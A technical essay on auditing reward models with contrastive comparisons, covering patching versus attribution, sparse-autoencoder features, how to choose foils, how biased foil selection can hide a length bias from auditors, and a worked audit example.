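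| Foil | A loses: layer 1 | A loses: layer 2 | A loses: layer 3 | Foil gains: layer 1 | Foil gains: layer 2 | Foil gains: layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| B3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Patching B3's layer 2 activity into A lowers A's score by 4 points. Layer 2 itself adds only 2 points to the margin, but the patch also stops layer 3 from adding its 2. Patching A's layer 2 activity into B3 raises B3's score by only 2 points, because B3 has no source. Someone who tested only for sufficiency with B3 would therefore underestimate how much A's score depends on layer 2.

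If an effect requires two components, copying good activity into the foil's run one component at a time reveals neither, while copying in the other direction reveals both. If either component is enough, copying into the foil's run reveals both and copying in the other direction reveals neither. This second case is common because networks often contain backups. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70% of a disabled component's effect.

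Patching can also be done without a second input, by setting a component's activity to zero or replacing it with its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the average slightly better because zero activity has no special meaning, which is also a problem with a baseline of zeros in integrated gradients. But Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, chose zeros because the effects of using averages varied much more from one reward model to another.

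Results from one kind of replacement may not carry over to another. *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) looked for circuits, sets of components that together produce a behavior. One circuit reproduced the full model's behavior well when the replacement activity came from specially written contrasting texts, but poorly when the researchers used zeros or averages. They had expected this because zeros and averages can produce activity unlike anything the network normally computes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that different replacements can yield different circuits for the same model and task.

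The replacement activity can also come from another network. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models on comparisons about helpfulness, harmlessness or both. Nearly half of the neurons they associated with each goal were also associated with the other. When they copied the activity of these shared neurons from the helpful and harmless models into a model trained on both goals, the two sources pushed its behavior in opposite directions. This experiment contrasts models instead of responses, so it can help explain why a model trained on both goals behaves differently from one trained on a single goal, but not why it scored A above B.

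### Attribution and patching in real reward models

Nadaf used reward-lens to compare layer-wise attribution with patching in Skywork and ArmoRM. Attribution covered most of the roughly 695 RewardBench pairs run through each model. The last layers contributed the most, and the final MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs in every category reported. In Skywork, the margin typically reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network.

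Patching ranked the sublayers differently from attribution. For one pair in each of three categories, Nadaf copied activity from the rejected response into the chosen one, one sublayer at a time, and ranked all 64 sublayers by how much the score changed. The table shows the correlation between this ranking and the ranking by attribution. A negative correlation means that sublayers ranked high by one method tended to rank low by the other.

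| Category | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | 0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | 0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the three largest attributions were in the last three MLPs, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points. The three largest patching effects were in the first two layers, at 30.31, 11.53 and 6.09 points. Nadaf concludes that attribution does not predict causal importance, and explains the mismatch by redundancy in the network, which can compensate for a change to a late layer but can't recover from damage to an early one.

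The evidence for this conclusion is limited. The patching comparison used only the first pair in each category, as Nadaf acknowledges, so each figure above the average describes one response and one foil. The p-values for the correlations treat the 64 sublayers as the sample, so they don't measure how the results would vary across pairs. Results can vary greatly from one input to another. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) gives an example in which a GPT-2 circuit found using one sentence about senators helped the model choose the right verb form in that sentence, but had the opposite effect on a sentence about teachers. Using a different foil for the same response might also change the ranking, as it does in the toy network.

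Redundancy can't explain the results for the final MLP, because no later layer can compensate. If we replace that MLP's output at the last token with its output at the foil's last token, the score must change by exactly the MLP's contribution to the margin, apart from the effects of rescaling. Yet Nadaf reports near-zero patching effects for the late MLPs with the largest attributions.

The cause may be how reward-lens handles responses of different lengths. It copies activity position by position, up to the length of the shorter response. If the foil is shorter, A's last token keeps its own activity. Patching the final MLP then has no effect, because the score depends on that MLP's output only at the last token. If the foil is longer, A's last token receives activity from partway through the foil. This is the same problem as comparing the 120th words of two free texts.

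The large effects in early layers may have a similar cause. Replacing all of A's activity with the foil's would change the score by the margin, which averages 6.4 points for the Skywork model's helpfulness pairs. Patching the first MLP alone changed the score by 30.31 points. Unless this pair had an unusually large margin, the patch probably produced an incoherent mix of the two texts that the network scored far below either one.

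Another weakness of the ArmoRM figures is that reward-lens uses the plain average of the 19 rating directions for both attribution and patching, instead of ArmoRM's prompt-dependent weights. The two rankings therefore describe a score that ArmoRM doesn't produce.

The toy network shows that attribution and patching can disagree for good reasons, so Nadaf's advice not to substitute one for the other is sound. But these correlations don't measure how large the disagreement usually is. A better test would use several foils for each response and many pairs of equal length that differ in only a few words, such as the two sentences about Jupiter and Saturn.

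### Sparse autoencoders

Layers are hard to interpret even when we know how much each one contributes, because a layer does many things at once. Sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues used on differences between embeddings, can also split a network's internal state into more meaningful parts. Each feature is then a direction $d_i$, and a weighted sum of these directions approximates the state:

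$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i + c.$$

Here $f_i$ is how active feature $i$ is (zero for most features), and $c$ is a constant.

An exploratory study in 2024 applied this method to a reward model with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers took the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps between the chosen and rejected responses, and measured how switching off a feature changed each score. Some features were superficial. For example, the model penalized web addresses and rewarded answers that included "Thank you. No problem!" Switching off the relevant features often closed only part of the score gap between two versions of an answer, so those features didn't fully explain it.

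Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into a reward model called SARM. They trained a sparse autoencoder on states from the middle of a Llama 3 model, using the last token of each sentence so that the features would capture the meaning of whole sentences. They then discarded the later layers and gave each feature a weight $w_i$, which they learned from comparisons with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The score is a plain sum:

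$$r(x, y) = \sum_i w_i\, f_i(x, y).$$

GPT-4o described each feature based on texts in which it was active. A feature it associated with calculations and programming had a weight of +0.00080, and one it associated with harmful advice had a weight of −0.00088. Despite its simpler structure, the largest version of SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, slightly above every other model in the team's comparison.

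### Can the weights explain a judgment without a foil?

SARM is the strongest case for explaining a reward model without a foil. Its weight on harmful advice is negative regardless of which response we score or what we compare it with. For other reward models, we can calculate $w^\top d_i$, the alignment of feature $i$ with the reward direction, without running the network on any text. It seems we could explain what a reward model rewards just by listing these numbers.

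The list does describe something real about the network, namely how much the score changes when a feature becomes more active and the others stay the same. To explain a judgment, however, we also need to know how active the feature was in each response:

$$r(x, A) - r(x, B) = \sum_i w_i\,\big[f_i(x, A) - f_i(x, B)\big].$$

For an ordinary reward model, $w^\top d_i$ replaces $w_i$, and the formula is approximate because the autoencoder doesn't reconstruct the states perfectly.

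Suppose response A and its foil both solve an algebra problem. The calculation feature has a weight of 0.8 and an activity of 5 in both, so it adds 4 points to each score and nothing to the margin. A feature for clear headings has a weight of only 0.1, but its activity is 4 in A and 0 in the foil, so it adds 0.4 points to the margin and may account for all of it. An auditor who ranked features by weight would wrongly choose the calculation feature to explain the margin.

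A feature's weight may not reflect preferences. Suppose a feature responds only to the topic, so it is equally active in every response to the same prompt. Raising its weight by $\delta$ adds $\delta f_i(x)$ to all those responses' scores. This is a prompt offset, so comparisons can't determine the weight, and a large positive value would not show that people like the feature. SARM's calculation feature may partly behave this way, since most answers to a math question contain calculations.

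A feature's description is another source of uncertainty. The SARM feature described as "ethical considerations" was active on a warning against requesting sensitive information by email, but also on "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." A positive weight on this feature might reward ethical advice, polite endings or both.

Researchers often use foils to decide which features to study. *SAFER* (2025) looks for features related to safety by first selecting those whose activity differs most between chosen and rejected responses. Zhang and colleagues used a similar difference to pick a safety feature in SARM. Multiplying its weight by a constant raised the scores of safe answers to dangerous requests and left most other scores nearly unchanged.

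Foils can also define the direction itself. To remove length bias, Fein and colleagues subtracted the average state for concise correct answers from the average state for verbose ones, and scaled the result to length 1 to get a direction $p$. They then removed the part of each state that lies along $p$. For any two responses, this changes the margin by

$$-(w^\top p)\; p^\top(h_A - h_B).$$

The first factor depends on the weights and the foils used to build $p$, while the second depends on the two responses being compared. Removing one such direction reduced biases related to length, hedging and position, but not sycophancy or the bias toward particular models' writing styles. If Fein and colleagues had used summaries as the concise answers, the direction would probably have reflected detail as well as length.

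Nadaf built directions for six concepts from contrasting examples and measured each direction's alignment with the reward direction by the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. In the Skywork model, the cosine was 0.26 for confidence and 0.25 for hedging. These concepts are near opposites, so we would expect their cosines to have opposite signs. The confident and hedging examples probably also differed from their foils in some shared way, such as being better written.

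Nadaf also added each direction to the state in varying amounts and found that the Skywork model's score rose in a straight line. If the direction is added to the final state, as it is by default, the straight line follows from the formula for the score, so it isn't separate causal evidence. Rescaling aside, adding $\alpha$ times a direction $v$ changes the score by $\alpha w^\top v$, so the slopes are about 2.8 to 2.9 times the cosines for all six concepts.

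In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) provide a more practical test of how much we can learn from the weights. They trained a sparse autoencoder on differences between the states of chosen and rejected responses, assigning certain features to attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. They then tried to reduce bias in five reward models by editing only the reward direction. One version of the edit used the autoencoder's direction for an attribute, and the other used the direction in which states tended to vary with that attribute across real responses.

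| Benchmark | Gain with the autoencoder's direction | Gain with the direction found in real responses |
|---|---|---|
| Hard pairings from RM-Bench | 0.5 points | 6.2 points |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 0.4 points | 15.7 points |
| JudgeBiasBench | 0.6 points | 6.0 points |

The second direction worked much better, so the geometry of the features was a poor guide to what needed correcting. But this direction may also capture other things that tend to accompany the attribute. It comes from responses to many prompts, so it can mix differences between responses with differences between topics, as the naive estimates of attribute effects can. The gains show that the edit was useful, but they don't show that it isolated the named attribute.

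The best attribute to correct also varied between benchmarks, although each reward model started with the same weights every time. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a single edit. One applied the same edit to every benchmark, whichever had worked best on held-out training data. The other chose an edit for each benchmark, based on how strongly the scores there varied with each attribute and how much each edit would change them. The two did about equally well on the RM-Bench pairings, where the same edit gained 6.6 points and choosing separately gained 6.2. Choosing separately did much better on Arena-StyleConflict (15.7 points against 10.1) and JudgeBiasBench (6.0 against 1.0). A developer could not have made these choices from the weights alone, because they depended on how the responses in each benchmark differed.

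## Choosing foils for an audit

An auditor who suspects that a reward model scores long answers too highly has to decide which responses to compare. The five main kinds of foil each suit a different question.

| Foil | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The rejected response in the training data | What could the model have learned from this label? | Differs from the chosen response in many ways |
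| A minimal edit | Does this attribute matter by itself? | Tests only attributes that somebody thought of |
| Another sample from the policy | What will training reinforce? | The policy changes during training |
| A response people would endorse | Does the model depart from the intended standard? | Expensive, and people disagree |
| An empty or average response | What lifts this response above the ordinary? | Often unlike any real alternative |

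### Rejected responses from the training data

The rejected response has the advantage that an annotator actually compared it with the chosen one. It also shows what the model could have learned from the pair. With the Bradley-Terry loss, a training step moves the reward direction $w$ by a multiple of

$$\big(1 - \sigma(m)\big)\,(h_c - h_r),$$

where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the final internal states for the chosen and rejected responses and $m$ is the margin between them. The step strengthens whatever differs between the two states. If the chosen answer was correct and also 200 words longer, one label pushes the model towards both correctness and length, whatever the annotator had in mind. The factor $1 - \sigma(m)$ gives the most weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

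This is the right foil for tracing a bias to its source, but it is a weak guide to future training, because the pairs often come from other language models. In *Chasing the Tail* (2025), GPT-4.1 labeled pairs written either by the policy itself, Qwen3-8B-Base, or by the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each set trained a reward model, which then guided GRPO training. The policy's own pairs led to a win rate of 26.8% and a score of 0.304 on HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Gemini's pairs led to 22.4% and 0.280. Using both sets raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score at 0.303. The paper suggests that the reward model learned superficial features from Gemini's pairs that appealed to GPT-4.1, which also judged the win rates. That is plausible, but one experiment with one policy can't establish it.

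### Minimal edits

To find out whether padding alone affects the score, an auditor can pad a response and change nothing else. In an example from He et al., the original answer is "You can expect around 70% accuracy." The padded version adds a sentence saying that accuracy should stay at about the 70% level. If the padded version scores higher, extra information can't be the reason. An edit like this comes close to satisfying Lipton's Difference Condition with a single difference. The experiments with RATE show that careful rewriting can avoid errors that occur in naive comparisons.

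The main weakness is that someone has to think of the attribute first. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model repeatedly propose and refine candidate biases. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open-weight reward model, often wrongly favored responses with redundant spacing, which few auditors would have thought to test, and responses with made-up content. A search like this can suggest edits, but the auditor should test them on new prompts, because some of the many candidates will look like biases by chance.

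A clean edit may also reveal a preference that is irrelevant in practice. If the policy never pads its answers, the reward model's preference for padding will have no effect until the policy starts padding them.

### Samples from the policy

GRPO training scores each response relative to the policy's other responses to the same prompt. An auditor who samples foils from the policy therefore makes the same kind of comparison that training uses, and can find effects that matter even though they look small. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so four responses that score 4.00, 4.01, 4.02 and 4.03 get the same normalized rewards (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34) as four that score 1, 2, 3 and 4. If the responses are equally good and each is slightly longer than the last, a length effect of 0.01 points determines the whole update.

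*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) measures each reward model's accuracy both on the initial policy's responses and on responses from UltraFeedback. It also reports the variance of the scores on the policy's responses. For two independent responses $y$ and $y'$ from the policy, this is half the average squared margin:

$$\text{Var}\big(r(x,y)\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

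An auditor can use its square root as a yardstick for judging whether a length effect of, say, 0.1 points is large.

Benchmark scores can't replace this test, because they do little to separate decent reward models from good ones in PPO training. Among eight strong reward models that Malik and colleagues list, the one with the lowest RewardBench 2 score produced the best language model.

*Reward Bias Substitution* gives a more general argument for using policy samples. It measures a reward model's reliance on length with a regression coefficient, which depends on the responses tested as well as on the model. For example, if extra words raise the scores of short answers and lower those of long ones, the sign of the coefficient depends on which answers the auditor tests.

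The paper also shows how an attempt to remove a bias can succeed on paper and fail in training. Its experiment trained a small Llama model by GRPO, using a Skywork reward model and subtracting a penalty for length:

$$\tilde{R}(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{100}.$$

With $\lambda$ set to 4 or 8, responses became shorter, as intended, but the language model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused both changes.

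The paper then proves that an auditor can't tell from scores on a fixed audit set whether a correction succeeded or instead moved the bias elsewhere or made the responses worse, even if the auditor knows the true reward of every response in the set. This is because the set may not contain the kinds of responses that the policy will write after the correction. Adding samples from the newly trained policy, and tracking other attributes as well as the corrected one, is enough to tell these outcomes apart. None of the 30 published corrections that the paper surveys came with this evidence.

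Policy samples differ from one another in many ways at once, so they can show that training will favor longer answers without showing that length is the reason. They also go out of date, since a policy that starts out concise may have no padded answers to compare but learn to write them later. *Reward Bias Substitution* therefore recommends testing corrections with at least two policies, after either best-of-n selection or further training.

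### Responses people would endorse

The foils discussed so far can show what a reward model favors, but an auditor needs a standard of quality to say that the model is wrong. Bharadwaj and colleagues provide good evidence for this. They tried to correct reward models' biases toward five attributes by having GPT-4o add each attribute to rejected responses, then training the models to keep preferring the chosen ones. The models then favored all five attributes less, and their average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

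For list formatting, however, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy from 40.6% to 44.4%. The original models had favored lists about as much as people did and sycophancy less than people did, so the training overcorrected. For length, disagreement fell by only 3.4 percentage points. A developer who measured only the reward model's preferences would have counted all five corrections as successes.

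People disagree about which response is better, as HelpSteer2's annotators did, and they may share the reward model's bias. An ideal answer written by an expert differs from a language model's answer in both style and quality, so a low score for it would be hard to interpret. It is usually better to show people pairs of policy samples, or the two versions of an edited response, and ask which they prefer, because the response they endorse is then one that the reward model would have to score anyway.

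### Empty and average responses

A reward model that only compares responses can score a single response if the other is left empty. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model that reads two responses in one template. To compare them, the developer scores the template with the responses in each order and subtracts one score from the other. PPO needs a separate score for each response, so the developer can leave the second response in the template empty.

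An empty response is a convenient foil, but most people who ask why an answer did well aren't wondering why it beat silence, since nearly any answer does. Empty responses may also be rare in the training data, which would make their scores unreliable. The comparison makes more sense for dangerous requests, where saying nothing may be better than answering, and a reward model that scores a harmful answer above an empty one has a clear fault.

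An auditor can avoid picking a single rival by comparing a response with an average. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026), a paper on improving reward models during training, includes two simple baselines that use a group of policy responses, and an auditor could borrow either. One uses the group's mean reward as the comparison value, and the other pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The mean shows what raises a response above the policy's usual standard, though effects can cancel out when averaged. The extreme pair shows the reward model's preferences most clearly but exaggerates how much typical responses differ.

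### Close foils and realistic foils

Minimal edits isolate one cause, while policy samples show the differences that training will act on. The two can give very different figures without either being wrong. Suppose a reward model gives 0.2 points for each 100 words of padding, and the policy's longer answers also contain useful details worth 1 point per 100 words. Edits that add only padding would give a length effect of 0.2 points per 100 words, while policy samples would suggest 1.2. At first, training would probably lengthen the answers mainly by adding useful details. If the policy ran out of them, the reward for padding would matter more.

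An auditor can sample responses from the policy and make minimal edits to them. The starting texts are realistic, and each pair differs mainly in one attribute. The edited pairs don't show which attributes tend to occur together in the policy's responses, so the auditor still needs the unedited samples.

### Formulate, approximate, explain

Merrick and Taly developed their three-step procedure for Shapley values, but it also suits other comparisons. The first step is to ask a contrastive question that specifies the references. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they suggest comparing it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, instead of with every essay. For a reward model, "Why did this answer score well?" might become "Why did this answer score higher than the policy's other correct answers to the same prompt?"

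The second step is to approximate the attributions. The auditor samples references that fit the question, calculates Shapley values against each one, and estimates the sampling error. For $N$ references and attributions with standard deviation $s$, the 95% confidence interval for the mean is

$$\bar{\phi} \pm \frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

In a model of bicycle rentals, the average attribution for the hour of day was −10 rentals when computed with 100 references, with an interval from −36 to 15. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to between 0 and 5.1. An auditor who stopped at 100 references and reported only the average would have gotten the sign wrong.

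The third step is to explain the whole set of attributions instead of just their mean. Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread and, if necessary, grouping references that give similar attributions. They grouped references this way for a highly educated person whom a model had rated unlikely to have a high income. The average attribution for education was only −0.01, but it was −0.47 against one group of references (2.1% of the total), −0.15 against another (10.2%) and +0.08 against a third (28.0%).

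These case studies show that an average can mislead, but they don't test whether people make better decisions after following the procedure. The confidence interval also covers only sampling error, so it can be very narrow even when the estimate is irrelevant to the question behind the audit.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The right-hand column below adapts it to reward models.

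| Item | What to state for a reward model |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The reward model, and whether the result explains a score, a margin or a preference probability |
| Features | Words, sentences or attributes, and how they were measured |
| Reference | The foils, their source and their number |
| Meaning of absence | Whether missing features take the foil's values, placeholders or nothing |
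| Path or combinations | The integration steps, or the orders in which features were added |
| Mathematical properties | For example, whether the attributions add up to the margin |
| Approximation | Sample sizes, random seeds and uncertainty |
| Sanity checks | Whether the attributions change when the model's weights are randomized |
| Faithfulness and stability | Tests of whether the attributions track the model's behavior and survive small changes to the input |
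| Known failure modes | For example, composite texts that nobody would write |

A report that covers all this can be short. One example, for a credit-risk model, takes a paragraph. It specifies the 14 features and the 1,000 reference records, and includes a warning that the method understates the joint effect of income and debt-to-income ratio because they are correlated.

Sarpong and Commey present the checklist as a proposal, and it covers only additive attributions, not edits or flip rates. They consider dependence on the baseline a failure only if researchers leave their baseline unstated or claim that their attribution is the only correct one. This standard is too lenient for an audit. An audit report should also state who chose the foils and whether they had already seen the scores, because someone can openly state a baseline that they picked to hide a bias.

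### How a choice of foils can hide a bias

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) shows how a company could do this without changing its model. In the paper's scenario, an auditor has found that the model favors one group and wants to know how much of the gap comes directly from a sensitive feature, such as sex. The auditor can run the model and has its outputs for everyone, but for privacy reasons the company supplies only a sample of the inputs.

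The company samples the disadvantaged group honestly and picks the references from the other group. If it gives reference $z_j$ a weight of $\omega_j$, the sensitive feature's attribution approaches

$$\sum_j \omega_j\, \phi(z_j),$$

where $\phi(z_j)$ is its attribution against that reference alone. The company shifts weight towards references that make the attribution small, while keeping the distribution of the model's outputs close to the original.

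Laberge and colleagues tried 46 such attacks on models trained on four datasets. The median attack reduced the sensitive feature's attribution by about 90% on two of the datasets and about 50% on the other two. In one example, gender went from the most negative attribution to the sixth. The auditor's statistical tests compared the outputs for the sample with those for the full dataset, and they consistently failed to detect the fraud. Stating the baseline therefore provides no protection, even though it gives the auditor the references needed to reproduce the attributions exactly.

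The toy reward model shows why matching outputs isn't enough. Suppose half of A's foils are like B2 and half are like B3. Their scores average 1, and length gets an attribution of 1 point. If the developer replaces them all with foils like B1, which are long but wrong, the average is still 1 and the total margin is still 4, but the attribution for length drops to 0. A test that compared the full range of scores would detect this crude swap, so the attack on real models makes subtler changes.

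Laberge and colleagues studied tabular data, not reward models, but any average of Shapley values over foils has the same form and the same weakness. Even an honest developer can end up hiding a bias. Suppose a reward model has a real length bias, and a test with any one set of foils has an 80% chance of finding it. A developer who tries five independent sets has a 67% chance that at least one test misses the bias. If the developer then decides that this set was the sensible one, the report will omit the bias. An auditor eager to find faults can make the opposite mistake. With a 5% false alarm rate, five independent tests of an unbiased model have a 23% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

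The best defence against foils chosen to flatter the model is for the auditor to draw them at random and fix the plan before seeing any scores. The plan should name the prompts, the sources of foils, the edits, any exclusions and the random seeds. Fixing the plan is not enough if the developer writes it, because a developer who knows the model well can choose flattering foils before seeing any scores.

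Using several types of foil makes it harder to hide a bias, since a selection that hides it with one type may fail to hide it with another. Reporting the spread across foils shows when an average conceals opposite effects, but it doesn't reveal a biased selection of foils. In the toy example, length gets exactly 0 against every substituted foil, so the spread would be small even though the selection is biased.

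Watson's method lets users choose references to suit their purposes, and he considers the objection that they will look for confirmation of what they already believe. He replies that there may be no data that meet their conditions, that statistical tests should expose unstable results from small groups, and that users who disagree will have to state their choices openly. The first two replies offer little protection with reward models, because an auditor can generate thousands of foils of almost any kind. Openness helps more, provided that the auditor also reports which comparisons they tried and left out.

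### The evidence for each recommendation

The evidence for these recommendations varies, and some rest only on argument.

| Recommendation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Use careful edits instead of naive comparisons to isolate an attribute | Experiments: RATE avoided known errors in controlled tests |
| Compare the model's preferences with people's before calling them faults | Experiments: the corrections by Bharadwaj and colleagues increased disagreement on two attributes |
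| Test corrections on samples from the newly trained policy | Proof, plus the length-penalty experiment in *Reward Bias Substitution* |
| Report the spread as well as the average | Case studies by Merrick and Taly |
| Don't let the developer select the foils | Experiments by Laberge and colleagues show the danger, but they didn't test this remedy |
| Fix the foils in advance | Argument from probability |
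| Use several types of foil | Mostly argument, though RM-Bench found opposite biases in two models with equal average accuracy |
| Make minimal edits to policy samples | Argument |
| Follow a reporting checklist | Argument |

### A worked audit of length bias

Suppose a developer plans to train a general-purpose assistant with GRPO and worries that a reward model will make it long-winded. The figures in this example are invented. Before scoring anything, the auditor writes down the question "Will training with this reward model make answers longer than people want?" The auditor then draws 400 prompts at random from the assistant's logs and has the current policy write 16 responses to each.

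For each prompt, the auditor picks one response at random and uses double rewriting to produce versions with and without padding. Half of these responses have fewer than 150 words. Three people also compare 300 pairs of policy responses that differ in length by at least 50 words. The majority prefers the shorter response in 150 pairs and the longer one in the other 150.

| Comparison | Result | Conclusion it supports |
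|---|---|---|
| Chosen and rejected responses in the training data | The chosen response is longer in 60% of pairs | The model could have learned to favor length from its labels |
| Padded and unpadded versions | Padding adds 0.05 points on average: +0.30 for short responses, −0.20 for long ones | The model rewards padding in short answers and penalizes it in long ones |
| Policy samples for the same prompt | Each extra 100 words goes with 0.4 more points | Training will probably favor longer answers at first |
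| Policy samples that people compared | The model favors the longer response in 40% of pairs where people prefer the shorter, and the shorter in 12% of pairs where they prefer the longer | The model's errors lean towards length |
| The average of the 16 samples | The top-scoring response is 45 words longer than average | Best-of-16 selection would lengthen answers |
| An empty response | Nearly every response scores higher | None about length |

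Someone who wanted to clear the reward model could report only the average effect of padding. The effects have a standard deviation of 0.56, so with 400 responses the 95% confidence interval runs from just below 0 to 0.10. "We found no significant effect of padding" would be true but misleading, because padding has opposite effects in short and long answers.

Padding lowers the scores of long answers, which seems to conflict with the finding that the policy's longer answers tend to score higher. Sarpong and Commey suggest several checks before treating a disagreement between methods as real, and similar checks are useful here. Both comparisons use the same score and the same measure of length. For long answers, the interval for the padding effect is −0.27 to −0.13, so sampling error can't explain the conflict.

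The remaining explanation is that the comparisons differ in content. The policy's longer answers may contain more detail, which padding doesn't add. The auditor tests this with another set of double rewrites that add relevant details to each response. The added details raise the score by 0.5 points on average, but people prefer the more detailed version in only 45% of pairs. Since the auditor thought of this test after seeing the other results, the report should label it exploratory.

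It would be a mistake to average the results into one "length bias" score, because they answer different questions. The report should start with the comparisons closest to the developer's decision, which here are the policy samples and people's choices between them. For a developer deciding whether to clean the training data, the chosen and rejected responses would come first. The summary could read:

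> Training with this reward model will probably make answers longer than people want. Among the current policy's answers to the same prompt, longer ones scored higher. The model also favored the longer answer in 40% of pairs where most people preferred the shorter one, but made the opposite error in only 12%. Padding raised the scores of answers under 150 words by 0.30 points but lowered those of longer answers by 0.20, so it does not fully explain why longer answers score higher. An exploratory test suggests that the model overvalues extra detail. We chose the prompts and foils at random, and planned all but the exploratory test before seeing any scores. The results apply to the current policy and may change as training proceeds.

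If the developer responds by adding a length penalty, the auditor should train at least two policies with the penalty, sample new responses from them and repeat the comparisons, measuring confidence, sycophancy and accuracy as well as length. Repeating the audit on the original 400 prompts and 6,400 responses would show that the penalty lowers the scores of long answers, which the developer already knows from the formula.
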